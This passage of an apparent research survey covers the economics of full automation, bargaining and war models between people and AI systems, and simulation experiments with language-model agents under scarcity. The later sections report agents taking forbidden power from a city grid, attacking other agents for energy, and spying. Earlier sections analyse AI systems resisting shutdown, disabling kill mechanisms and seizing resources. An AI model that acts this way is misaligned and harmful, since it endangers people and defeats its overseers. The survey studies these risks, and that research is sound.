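|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 1,000 | 500 kg | 0.5 kg |
| Person | 1 | 0.1 kg | 0.1 kg |

If a machine is a thousand times better than a person at repairs and five thousand times better at growing grain, the person still has a comparative advantage in repairs, because they give up less grain for each one. When machines do both jobs, a repair sells for 0.5 kg of grain. The person gets five times as much grain by selling repairs as by growing it, and customers have no reason to refuse the trade. But someone who needs 1 kg of grain a day still goes hungry, with nothing left for housing or heating.

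Further progress in machines can help or hurt the person. If machines become twice as good at growing grain, a repair sells for 1 kg and the person has barely enough to eat. If they become ten times as good at repairs instead, a repair sells for 0.05 kg, and the person would do better to grow 0.1 kg alone. Trade never leaves people worse off than providing for themselves would, but this doesn't protect people who couldn't survive that way, and growing even 0.1 kg takes land.

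If machines specialised in grain and left all the repairs to people, the price of repairs would rise until it paid to have machines do repairs too. Restrepo illustrates this with bread and wine in *We Wont Be Missed*, a set of conference slides. If machines made only bread and people made all the wine, the supply of bread would keep growing while the supply of wine stayed the same, and eventually it would pay to have machines make wine as well. Trade theory allows for this, because a large country may produce both goods and set the price at which a small one trades.

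Noah Smith makes the best case for high wages in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, which he wrote in 2024 and reposted with clarifications two years later. Computing power is limited, and people don't use it up when they work. Suppose a certain amount of it can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor can produce only $200. It still makes sense for the human to see the patient, because the AI produces $1,000 more as an engineer than as a doctor. Smith argues that this holds even if AI becomes cheaper and more plentiful. A richer society would want more from AI, so the value of its best alternative use would keep rising, and people might earn far more than they do now.

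Restrepo's model supports part of this, because computing power never becomes worthless in it and so human labour doesn't either. But the value of a unit of computing power falls during the transition and then levels off, unless technology keeps improving. If an appointment with a human doctor is a fifth as good as one with the AI, it can earn at most a fifth of what the computing power could earn elsewhere. That limit is $400 in Smith's example. If computing power became so abundant that its best alternative use paid only $20, the limit would fall to $4.

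Korinek had already replied to the general argument in an interview published as *5 Quick Questions for … Economist Anton Korinek on AI* (Pethokoukis, 2022). He said the theory predicts that both sides can gain from an exchange, but not that the terms will let people make a living. Barnett makes the same point. The theory shows that people will have something useful to do, which was never really in doubt.

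Smith concedes much of this. His argument depends on a limit that affects AI but not people, and energy and land limit both. If owners of AI systems could turn any amount of energy into computing power, they might bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford fuel or food, and he notes that people got rid of most of their horses when land and labour had better uses. He thinks chips are more likely to be the bottleneck, because the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years while energy prices have changed little. But he also wants laws to stop data centres from using too much of the energy and land that people need. High wages would then depend on politics as well as on comparative advantage.

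### Work that people want other people to do

People might also keep earning if customers cared whether a human did the work. In April 2026, the economist Alex Imas argued in *What will be scarce?* that the "relational sector" would become a large part of rich economies. This sector consists of goods and services that are valuable partly because a human provides them, such as teaching, therapy, hospitality, live performance and handmade clothes. As AI makes ordinary goods cheap, people have more money left over, and Imas expects them to spend much of it on these goods and services.

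Something similar happened to farming, which employed about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 percent now. As incomes rose, people spent the extra money on things other than food. Imas cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute over 75 percent of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and the rest to changes in relative prices. Richer American households also spend disproportionately on entertainment, education and eating out.

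Imas's own experiments concern exclusivity. Participants were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that a random group of other people couldn't have it. In a study with Graelin Mandel, participants bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of human-made prints by 44 percent, but of AI-generated ones by only 21 percent. Imas attributes the difference to a sense that anything AI helped to make is easy to reproduce, however few copies exist. The experiments suggest that people pay extra for exclusivity and find less of it in AI-made work, but they don't show that people would spend a large part of their income on human services. Someone who pays more for an exclusive print may not care whether a human or a machine cuts their hair.

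In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell objects that rich people have probably spent more than poor people on human performers since the Dark Ages. Society has since become hundreds of times richer, yet it spends almost none of its income on them, presumably because inventors kept creating other things to buy. AI would speed up such inventions, so what billionaires buy today doesn't show what everyone would buy in a much richer future. Imas answers this kind of argument by saying that his category is much broader than performers. It includes care and education, and the sectors he has in mind already employ nearly 50 million Americans. He claims only that labour's share wouldn't shrink to zero, not that it would stay where it is.

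In Restrepo's terms, they disagree about whether such work is essential or supplementary. Korinek and Suh model the essential case with "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges, which society might reserve for people even when machines could do them. By their formula, if such jobs made up 1 percent of all tasks, labour would be scarce again once the economy had more than 99 units of capital per worker, and wages would then grow along with output. If the work is supplementary, customers buy something else when it becomes expensive, so wages can't rise very far. Restrepo doubts that cultural work could be a bottleneck, and says that even an art form that everybody considered infinitely valuable would make only a few people rich.

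Wage statistics for people still in work could also be misleading. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, find that total labour income can shrink near full automation while average pay in the surviving jobs stays the same or rises. For example, if 100 jobs that each pay 1 are replaced by 20 that each pay 1.5, average pay rises by half, but total labour income falls from 100 to 30.

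### Living from capital

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to drive wages down, possibly below subsistence, but still expect most people to become much richer. People would live on investments, rents and government payments, as pensioners do now. They compare this to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94 percent of the workforce and citizens enjoy generous benefits, including minimum pensions of more than $5,700 a month. After full automation, machines would do the migrants' work and all of humanity would be in the citizens' position. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil have an interest in this conclusion, since their company is working towards full automation.

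How well a household would do depends on what it owns. Suppose full automation multiplies output by ten, and capital's share of income rises from 40 percent to almost 100. Total capital income then grows 25-fold. If wages disappear, a household that used to get 10 percent of its income from capital ends up with two and a half times its old income. A household that got 4 percent breaks even, one that got 2 percent loses half its income, and one that owned nothing has no income.

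Even this assumes that each household keeps its share of the capital stock. Most of the new income comes from new machines, which belong to whoever paid for them. A household that spends everything it earns gains only if its existing assets earn a higher return or rise in price.

Edhan and Hellman's model concerns who pays for these machines. They treat AI systems as "artificial labour", which does the work of people but can be owned and accumulated by investors like capital. Automation is expensive, and at first some of the money comes from workers' savings. Rapid automation could therefore cut the wages that help to finance it, and stall. This danger ends at what they call "breakaway", when the owners of capital and artificial labour save enough to pay for further automation.

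Suppose output is 100, workers get 60 of it and save 5 percent, and owners get 40 and save 30 percent. If keeping automation going takes an investment of 14, the owners save only 12 and need some of the workers' 3. If automation then shifts income so that the owners get 50, they save 15 and no longer need the workers' savings. Automation could become more secure in this way even if it reduced output, as long as it moved enough income to people who invest in machines. With output of 95 and an owners' share of 55 percent, the owners would still save almost 16.

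After breakaway, the owners no longer need workers' savings, and under full automation they don't need workers' labour either. People who own nothing would then need somebody to give them an income. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that such people might starve, but consider the risk quite small in rich democracies. Governments there have raised social spending from under 10 percent of output in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35 percent now, even though many wealthy people would prefer lower taxes. Barnett and colleagues calculate that if US tax revenue grew tenfold along with output, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay the average adult more than $150,000 a year.

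Trammell gives another reason for optimism. Governments now limit redistribution partly because high taxes discourage productive people from working, but taxes wouldn't discourage robots. However, the historical evidence that rich societies share a great deal comes entirely from economies that needed their workers, who could strike or stop paying taxes if they got too little. It doesn't show that rich societies would still do so if they didn't need workers. And $150,000 would buy much less than it does today if demand from machines had raised the price of land and energy.

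The promise is weakest for people in countries that own few machines. Qatar gives benefits to its citizens but not to the migrants who do most of the work, which shows how sharply a rich state can limit who shares in its wealth. Korinek warned in the interview with Pethokoukis that poorer countries are more exposed because cheap labour is what they have to sell. If machines made that labour worthless, these countries' governments would have little to redistribute, and their people would depend on foreigners' willingness to share.

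## Models of bargaining, theft and war

In most growth models everyone respects property, so a machine can acquire land only by paying for it. If the stronger party can take the land instead, the outcome depends on what it would gain and lose by doing so.

### An economy without property rights

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans borrows the "jungle" model of the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. Everyone in the jungle can take everything from anyone weaker. Fighting uses up no resources, and the weak can't band together. Gans adds an AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips, based on Bostrom's example of a machine that turns the whole Earth into paperclip factories. The AI takes everything if it is stronger than every human and can always make more paperclips with more resources.

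If the AI has a use for only some of the resources, people keep the rest. Paperclips need metal and machinery, so an AI that makes them would at first have no use for farmland. But it could look for ways to make paperclips from other things. In Gans's model, it keeps investing in research until one more unit of spending opens up only one more unit of usable resources. Suppose the world contains 150 units, and spending θ units on research lets the AI use 10√θ of them. It spends 25, uses 50 in total and leaves 100 alone. If research were twice as productive, it would use all 150. People therefore can't count on keeping resources just because an AI system has no use for them now, since it may find one later.

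Gans also assumes that the AI starts with no strength and must spend resources to build it, so it compares what the next strongest person owns with the resources needed to overpower them. Suppose people own 100 units in equal shares, and becoming stronger than a fraction y of them requires 100y² units. The AI spends 25 units to take 50 from the weaker half of the population, then stops because overpowering the next person would require more than that person owns. If it required only 40y² units, the AI would spend 40 and take all 100.

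The AI also starts with no resources, and each step can use only what it has already taken. It therefore cannot begin by theft unless robbing the weakest person requires no resources, although it might get its first resources through persuasion or trade instead. In this model, defending the easiest targets could stop the process before it started.

### Whether an AI system would hold back

Gans argues that an AI whose goal is to make paperclips might choose not to become powerful. He assumes that an AI system can improve itself only by building specialised AI systems with goals of their own. To gain strength, the paperclip AI would have to switch on a second system whose goal was to accumulate power. That system would soon be stronger than its maker and would take everything its maker had, so no paperclips would get made. The paperclip AI foresees this and never switches it on, though it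 does build research systems, which can't seize anything. In this model, the AI risks losing control of the systems it creates, just as people do.

Gans argues that the AI could not solve this problem by giving the second system the goal of supplying it with resources for paperclips, because the second system could never be certain that its job was done. It might keep gathering strength in case its maker needed more, and use up resources that the maker wanted for paperclips. He admits that his argument fails if an AI system can become more powerful while keeping its original goal, and says that his paper can't settle whether this is possible. An AI system that could copy itself exactly onto more hardware would come close to doing this, since the copies would have the same goal. People might also build the power-seeking system themselves, for military use for example.

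In Korinek's model, people who own no land become poorer as machines multiply, even though nobody steals anything. Gans therefore goes too far in concluding that an AI system without power would have to get its resources by voluntary trade and so couldn't make humans worse off.

### Why there is usually a better deal than war

Fighting is free in the jungle, but real wars use up weapons and destroy some of what the two sides are fighting over. The political scientist James Fearon based a theory on this fact in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Two sides dispute a stock of resources worth 1. Side A would win a war with probability p, and the war would destroy a fraction d of the resources. On average, war gives A

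p × (1 − d)

and gives B

(1 − p) × (1 − d)

If war would destroy a share d of the resource, the two sides' expected results from fighting add up to 1 − d, so both do better if each gets its expected result plus part of the d that peace saves. If the odds are even and war would destroy 20 percent, each side expects 40 percent from fighting, and both prefer any split that gives each more than that. Game Theory 101's *The Algebraic Bargaining Model of War* stresses that such a deal exists whatever the odds, as long as war causes some loss.

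The deal can still be very bad for the weaker side. If A has a 90 percent chance of winning, B gets between 8 and 28 percent. If A's chance is 99.9 percent and war would destroy only a thousandth of the resources, B gets between 0.1 and 0.2 percent. Whether people could live on that depends on what the two sides are dividing. A tenth of a percent of the Sun's output is about two million times the sunlight that reaches Earth, but the same share of Earth's farmland would feed only a tiny fraction of humanity.

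Fearon gives three reasons why wars happen even though a deal that both sides would prefer nearly always exists. One is hidden information. Suppose war would destroy 20 percent of what is being fought over, and A thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning while B thinks its own chance is 60 percent. A expects 56 percent from war and B expects 48, which add up to more than 100, so no split can satisfy both. They could share what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength, and revealing a secret weapon might help the other side defend against it.

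Another reason is a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one of them will later gain from breaking it. Finally, the sides may be fighting over something they can't divide, such as a throne. Fearon thought this explained few wars, since the side that gives up the throne can accept money or land instead.

### Obstacles to a deal between people and AI systems

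In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this theory to AI systems with roughly human abilities, goals that conflict with ours, and the capacity to plan around what others will do. He argues that hidden information and commitment problems would both be worse between humans and these systems than they are between countries.

Armies can count each other's tanks and study past wars, but nobody has fought a war against AI systems. A system's score on a multiple-choice test reveals little about its chance of winning a war. Its plans are hard to read from its internal workings, and it may behave differently in a new situation. Goldstein recognises that these points show only that the outcome would be uncertain, and that two equally uncertain sides can still agree on the odds. He therefore adds that their estimates would differ, because AI systems may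 analyse evidence in unfamiliar ways and many people may refuse to believe that software could defeat them.

The commitment problem comes from changes in power. AI systems are likely to grow stronger as developers add computing power and data, and some abilities may appear suddenly. Progress could become even faster if AI systems help improve their successors. People would have little reason to trust a deal that the AI systems could later renegotiate from a stronger position. Slow changes are less dangerous because the two sides can keep adjusting the terms.

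Some deals would change the balance of power. If people let an AI system improve itself, even a little, it becomes better placed to demand more, while people become better placed to dictate terms if the system accepts an off-switch. Fearon's similar example is the Golan Heights, where whichever side holds the high ground has an advantage in the next dispute.

Goldstein also argues that a war between people and AI systems would be hard to limit. Human enemies often stop at a coastline, spare cities or avoid using gas without any formal agreement. The economist Thomas Schelling called such conspicuous limits focal points. They work best when both sides have the same thing to lose, but AI systems might have no civilians or cities, and their data centres might be inside human cities. In Goldstein's illustrative payoffs, each side limits the war only if it thinks the other is more likely than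 not to do the same.

Goldstein suggests measuring AI abilities better, capping their growth, and giving AI systems a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, so that there would be a border to respect. The territory would work against the other two remedies, because people couldn't easily inspect it, which would make AI systems' strength harder to measure and a cap harder to enforce. Goldstein's argument shows that the usual reasons for peace may be missing, but he doesn't put a number on the risk of war.

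### How growth can cause a war

A richer future could make fighting more attractive, contrary to what the abundance argument assumes. Suppose people have a 70 percent chance of winning a war against AI systems today, but only a 10 percent chance tomorrow. Each side loses 50 by fighting, and the winner takes all output from both days. Today's output is 100.

If tomorrow's output is also 100, war today gives people 0.7 × 200 − 50 = 90 on average. In a peaceful deal, they could get up to 100 today. Tomorrow the AI systems could expect 0.9 × 100 − 50 = 40 from fighting, so they would accept any deal that gave them at least 40, which leaves up to 60 for people. Peace is therefore worth up to 160 to people, compared with 90 from war, so a deal is possible.

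Now suppose that tomorrow's output is 1,000. War today gives people 0.7 × 1,100 − 50 = 720. Tomorrow the AI systems could expect 850 from fighting, so people could keep at most 150. Peace is then worth at most 250 to them, so they do better by attacking today.

| Tomorrow's output | War today | Peace, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 160 |
| 1,000 | 720 | 250 |
| 1,000, or 200 after a war | 160 | 250 |

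The war in the second row is wasteful. Without it, there would be 1,100 to share, and both sides would prefer a deal that gave people 750 and the AI systems 350. The AI systems would promise this today, but tomorrow they would rather fight than hand over more than 150. People know this, so they would not believe the promise.

In general, people attack if the fall in their chance of winning, multiplied by tomorrow's output, exceeds 130. This threshold is the 100 that war costs the two sides together, plus 30 because people might get all of today's output of 100 in a deal but expect only 70 percent of it from a war. If their chance of winning falls by 60 percentage points, tomorrow's output only has to exceed about 217. If tomorrow's output is 1,000, a fall from 70 to 56 percent is enough. An economy growing at 30 percent a year would pass 217 in three years, so the danger depends heavily on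 how long people would have to wait before they could renegotiate.

The last row shows that this war could be prevented if fighting would destroy the machines and knowledge that tomorrow's output depends on, because the winner would then gain less. In this example, peace becomes the better choice again if war would cut tomorrow's output to less than about 329. Growth that depends on fragile factories and on cooperation between the two sides is therefore safer than growth that a winner could take over.

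The example also assumes that people value output linearly. If 250 were enough to satisfy people fully, they would gain nothing from gambling for more. Abundance would then favour peace, as its defenders expect. Governments that fear losing control might still attack, since they care about more than their share of output.

In 2000, the economists Michelle Garfinkel and Stergios Skaperdas reached a similar conclusion without assuming that power shifts from one side to the other. They argued that war can be worthwhile even when both sides are fully informed, because the winner gains a lasting advantage. For illustration, suppose two equally strong sides share an output of 100 a year, and each spends 20 on weapons, which leaves each with 30. A war would use up all of the first year's output, but afterwards the winner would get 100 a year and need no army. Over two years, each side would get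 60 from peace and an average of 50 from war. Over three years the figures are 90 and 100, and over ten years they are 300 and 450.

Game theorists often expect the opposite, that sides who care about the future will cooperate because cheating today spoils later cooperation. That works if the cheated side survives to retaliate. A side that expects to eliminate its rival doesn't have to worry about retaliation, and the longer the future, the more it gains. Disarming would be better still in this example, since each side would get 50 every year without a war. But each side could then win by secretly keeping its weapons, so each would need a way to check that the other had disarmed.

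### Legal rights for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that trade could make the future a reason for peace. They begin with the present legal position, in which an AI system is the property of the company that made it. A company will want to shut down or retrain a system that only partly shares its goals, because a better one would be worth more. The system will want to prevent this, and since the law and the police would back the company, it has a reason to disable people in general. The model treats people and AI systems as two players, who can each attack or ignore the other. The first number in each cell is the AI systems' payoff and the second is people's:

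| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI systems ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

In a prisoner's dilemma between humans and an AI system, each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does. So both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Threats of punishment don't help, because an AI system that already expects people to switch it off has little more to lose.

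A right not to be switched off might not help either. It would take something from people and give it to AI systems, so people would be tempted to withdraw it later. It may also be impossible to set at the right level. Under it, people would still make AI systems work for them but would treat them less badly. The AI systems must get more than 1,000, or they would rebel, and people must get more than 3,000, or they would rather leave the AI systems alone. This is possible if a one-sided attack is worth 5,000 but not if it is worth 3,999, because the two shares must total more than 4,000.

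Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which companies already have. A contract not to start a war would be useless, since no court would survive to enforce it. But courts could enforce many small trades, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine. If each trade gives each side a payoff of 3, after 1,667 trades each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could get from a successful attack.

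This calculation leaves out what the winner could earn after the war. If the winner could earn 2 a round alone on top of the 5,000, trade would overtake war only after 5,000 rounds, and if it could earn 4 a round, trade would never catch up. Garfinkel and Skaperdas reach the opposite conclusion about the future because their winner keeps everything and needs nothing from the loser. Trade can therefore keep the peace only if AI systems gain more from living people than from using those people's resources themselves.

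The calculation also assumes that the trading partners will be around long enough. Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting and say that including it would generally just require more rounds. But if each round has more than a 0.06 percent chance of being the last, the expected total from trade never reaches 5,000, even with unlimited rounds. Trade might end because AI systems no longer needed anything people could make. Salib and Goldstein accept that their remedy fails in that case, and they rely on comparative advantage to postpone it. Like Noah Smith's argument about wages, that argument works only if AI systems are short of something people don't need, such as chips. An AI system short of energy, which people also need, would do better to seize the power stations and let people starve.

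They also argue that an AI system would have to be extremely powerful before it could ignore what it might lose in a war. It would need to win quickly, at little risk, and before people could destroy the resources it wanted. People could set up a mechanism to destroy those resources automatically if they lost. This would reduce what an AI system could gain by attacking, but the system might try to disable the mechanism first, and an accident could be catastrophic.

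Even if trade is worth more than 5,000 to each side, both may attack, because a side that expects an attack does best by attacking too. If trade is worth 6,000 and the other payoffs stay the same, each side should keep the peace only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do so. If trade is worth 10,000, the threshold falls to 17 percent. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would help here too, by signalling that people intend to trade.

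They cite a review that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. This is some evidence that trade promotes peace, but countries that expect to stay at peace also have more reason to trade with each other. None of these studies covers a case where one partner might soon no longer need the other.

Rights could also make AI systems more dangerous by letting them buy computers and weapons. Salib and Goldstein would therefore make the rights conditional on good behaviour, and would not give AI systems a right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. These freedoms might be very valuable to AI systems, so the systems would have a strong reason to evade the limits.

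Property rights for AI systems could make war less likely, but they could also reduce what people own in peacetime, since Korinek's growth model suggests that people do better when machines can't own land. One compromise would be to let AI systems own computers and money but not land or energy supplies, though people would then have to enforce that rule as well.

Finally, humanity consists of many players with different incentives. Salib and Goldstein point out that a company that shuts down a faulty AI system gets the benefit, while everyone shares the risk of retaliation. Even if peace would be better for humanity as a whole, one company might start a conflict that others would have given something up to avoid.

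### Whether AI systems would uphold human property

In the 2009 blog post *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson argued that people should worry less about whether machines share human values and more about whether they share human laws. He reasoned that machines would need property law to trade and keep the peace with one another. If they robbed people, each machine would have to consider whether it might be robbed next. They would therefore tend to respect human property to protect their own, even if they didn't care about people. Gans similarly suggests that AI systems might gain more from the protection of property rights than from violating them.

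The reply is that AI systems could keep property law for themselves and exclude humans from it. Laws have often protected members of one group while allowing them to rob outsiders, and the members didn't all conclude they would be next. AI systems could easily tell people from other AI systems, so they could rob people and still trust their contracts with each other.

How much this reply matters depends on how much AI systems would gain by taking people's property and how much doing so would endanger their own. Suppose AI systems own 90 percent of all wealth and people own 10. Taking the remaining 10 percent would leave the AI systems worse off, on average, if it added more than 10 percentage points to the chance that their own legal order collapsed and left them with nothing. If people owned only 1 percent, an added risk of just over one point would be enough to deter the AI systems. A small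 human share is therefore easier to protect than a large one, and in a rich enough economy it might still support everyone comfortably.

Hanson's argument is strongest if there are many AI systems with different goals and a wide range of abilities. The weaker ones would have a good reason to oppose any rule under which the strong may rob the weak. They might also trade with people, own shares in the same companies and use the same courts, so excluding people would disrupt their own business. If most AI systems were copies that wanted the same thing, they would hardly need property law among themselves. Salib and Goldstein think this is plausible for the first AI systems with human-level abilities, whose copies might act as a single decision-maker.

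AI systems that controlled the government could also take human wealth without abolishing property, by taxing land until its human owners had to sell. Salib and Goldstein observe that foreign residents and companies can't vote, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their property becomes worthless, because doing so would destroy the benefits of dealing with them. But this incentive again protects people only while they have something to offer.

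### Moving apart

Another proposal, which would reduce the need for law or trade, is for AI systems to leave Earth alone and expand in places where people have little use for the resources, such as the asteroid belt or orbits close to the Sun. People would only have to make seizing Earth more trouble than the alternatives, not impossible. If extracting a tonne of metal costs an AI system 1 unit on Earth and 3 in space, resistance that adds more than 2 units to the cost on Earth makes space the better choice.

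Separation would also change the earlier example, in which people attacked because they wanted a share of tomorrow's output of 1,000. Suppose 900 of this comes from space and people have no use for it. They then care only about Earth's 100, so the first row of the table applies, where war is worth 90 to them and peace up to 160. Fighting over Earth tomorrow would give the AI systems a 90 percent chance of gaining 100, so they would let people keep everything on Earth if they would lose more than 90 in the fighting. The edge of the atmosphere might serve as a focal point, like a coastline.

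Separation would be difficult to achieve because AI systems would at first depend on Earth's metal and power, just as people do. People could supply these in return for a promise to leave. But the AI systems would become far stronger once they controlled resources in space, and nobody on Earth could then hold them to the promise. The deal would therefore shift power, as would an agreement to let AI systems improve themselves.

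The expense of attacking Earth might not deter AI systems forever, either. An attack that would use up most of their wealth today might use up very little once they had the asteroid belt. They would also have less to gain by then, since Earth's resources would be tiny compared with what they already owned, so peace would depend on whether the gain shrank faster than the expense. Even if they didn't need Earth's resources, they might return to stop people from building a new generation of AI systems, which might compete with them for everything beyond Earth.

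## Experiments with language models under scarcity

Models of growth, bargaining and war have to assume how AI systems would behave. Researchers can also observe behaviour directly, by giving language models a limited resource in a simulated world and counting how often they share it, overuse it or take it from others. If abundance reduces conflict, language models should overuse the resource and take it from others less often when it is plentiful, so the most useful experiments run the same game with a scarce and a plentiful supply. In *ALYMPICS* (2023), an early example, players who began with little played more aggressively and fewer of them survived, while those who began with plenty played more conservatively.

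### A shared lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation that several later studies have adapted. In its best-known version, five agents running the same language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses how much to catch. The catches then become public and the agents talk. If fewer than 5 tonnes of fish remain, the stock collapses for good. Otherwise it doubles, up to the 100-tonne limit.

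Five agents can therefore catch 10 tonnes each every month indefinitely. If they catch 12 each, the stock falls from 100 tonnes to 80 after one month and to 40 after two, and in the third month they empty the lake. Two other versions, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same arithmetic.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, with five runs of each version, and counted how often the resource lasted 12 months. GPT-4o did best, with 8 successes in 15 runs. Claude 3 Opus had 7, and most models had none. When agents using the four most successful models couldn't talk to each other, they overused the resource by 22 percent more, because they could no longer agree on a safe limit as they had in most conversations.

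These groups failed although the lake could have supported them all. Piatti and colleagues blame a lack of foresight. When a model chose its catch in isolation, the amount was sustainable at most 30 percent of the time. A one-sentence reminder of what would happen if everyone took too much made the resource last four months longer on average. Greed also mattered, since adding one selfish newcomer reduced GPT-4o's successes from 8 to 5.

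### The same lake with fewer fish

GovSim's agents don't need to eat, so it can't show what happens when there isn't enough for everyone. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, added that need and tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each of the five agents needs 7 units of fish a round, or 35 in total, and drops out permanently if its catch and savings can't cover this. In half of the main runs, the agents could also write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. A law could limit catches, move savings from one agent to another or expel a member. Rehm ran each combination 40 times and counted the groups that lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving:

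| Sustainable catch per round | Successes without laws | Successes with laws | Average survivors without laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 throughout | 21 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 3.1 |
| Falls to 32.5 | 2 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 0.5 |
| Falls to 28 | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 | 0.5 |

Part of this drop was unavoidable, because a catch of 28 feeds only four agents. But in the middle row, hardly anyone survived even though the average supply over the whole game was exactly enough for five. The agents would have had to save fish early for the lean rounds later, so the result reflects poor planning as well as rivalry. The benefit of laws in the first row is uncertain, since it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

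In a test that bears more directly on abundance, Rehm gave groups on the poorest lake a shared treasury of 100 units, which they could distribute by passing a law. Successes rose from 1 to 11 out of 40 runs, and in ten of the 11 all five members were still present. The agents almost stopped proposing to expel one another once they had another way to cover the shortage. The shortage was at most 7 units a round, or 84 over the game, so the treasury could have covered all of it if the agents had kept the lake full, but they still failed in 29 of the 40 runs.

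### An energy reserve

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fish with electricity. Four copies of a model play electricity users who have a surplus by day and a shortage at night. They can store power privately, add to a shared reserve, draw from it, or cut some of their demand. They are told to keep their own supply running, and they can't communicate. The versions of the game differ only in how fast the reserve refills.

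GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all preserved the reserve when its fastest refill rate matched or exceeded demand, but overdrew it when demand was 10 or 20 percent above that rate. In the 20 percent case, their early requests averaged 1.21 times the fastest refill rate, and the reserve sank below its most productive level between rounds 5 and 7. The agents later had less power for themselves.

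In this game, unlike in Rehm's, a supply that exactly met demand was sufficient, probably because it did so in every round and nobody had to save for a decline. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even in the scarce version, purely selfish users would have preserved the reserve if they valued each round only 5 percent less than the one before. The agents behaved as though they cared much less about the future. The experiment supports the claim that abundance prevents damage, but the damage came from impatience, and bargaining theory explains wars between sides that do think ahead.

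### Taking power from people

*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) tests whether agents will take resources that belong to humans, which neither of the earlier games lets them do. In its simulation, DECIDE-SIM, four copies of a model try to survive 13 turns, and each needs about 12.5 units of power to do so. They can draw on a small shared battery, give each other power, or take 10 units at a time from a city grid. Each agent is told in its prompt, or written instructions, that the grid supplies hospitals and homes and that using it is forbidden because it harms people.

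Agents start with 10, 15 or 30 units each. With 10, they can all survive if they divide the battery equally. With 15 or 30, they already have enough and don't need to take anything. Mohammadi and Yavari ran 11 models ten times at each level. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never used the grid at any level, while five of the models changed their behaviour significantly with the supply. The table gives the share of turns in which agents took power from the grid for two of the worst offenders, with and without extra lines in the prompt telling the agent that it feels guilty after doing so and satisfied after sharing power:

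| Model and prompt | Start with 10 | Start with 15 | Start with 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69% | 65% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, with moral lines | 16% | 14% | 5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 60% | 53% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, with moral lines | 40% | 11% | 3% |

Abundance reduced theft by both models, but just having enough made little difference. With the standard prompt, raising the supply from 10 units to 15 removed the need to take anything but reduced theft by only 4 to 7 percentage points. Doubling the supply from there reduced it by another 16 to 18 points. Even then, Qwen's four agents took from the grid about 20 times a game, gaining roughly 200 units they had no use for.

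The moral lines reduced Gemini's theft far more than tripling its supply did. For Qwen, they cut theft by about nine-tenths when power was plentiful, compared with about a third when it was scarce. This suggests that abundance and good instructions can reinforce each other, although two models are weak evidence for a general rule.

### Killing for the last of the energy

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, gave their agents no goal. Their simulation is modelled on Sugarscape, a classic 1990s program in which simple agents gather food on a grid. The language-model agents can move, collect energy, share it, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. They die when they run out of energy.

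In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere, so an attack could only postpone the winner's death. GPT-4o attacked in 83 percent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 50 percent. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 percent of trials.

The study doesn't show whether abundance would have prevented these attacks. Masumori and Ikegami ran a simulation with abundant food, in which the population grew rapidly, but they disabled attacking and sharing and used only GPT-4o-mini, which had never attacked in the harsh test. In a third simulation, which capped the population at 60, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes attacked even though food was available.

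GPT-4o attacked in 83 percent of trials, but in only 17 percent when an added sentence told it that it was a player in a simulation game. Every rate in the test is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests about six trials per model with each wording. If so, GPT-4o attacked five times without the sentence and once with it, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of the trials with either wording.

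### Enough food, but in someone else's hands

In *Survival Games* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), language models play a robot and two humans in an isolated town. One of the humans owns the robot. Each character begins with 15 units of food and needs three a day to stay healthy, and no more food arrives. Another program reads the records and counts wrongdoing by the robot, such as theft, deception or spying on the others.

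Over three runs per model, a robot controlled by DeepSeek-R1 committed an average of 4.3 violations, nearly all of them spying. GPT-4o's robot committed none. No robot stole anything, but this is weak evidence of restraint under scarcity because the characters were so bad at feeding themselves. For example, GPT-4o's robot died after two days with 12 of its 15 units uneaten.

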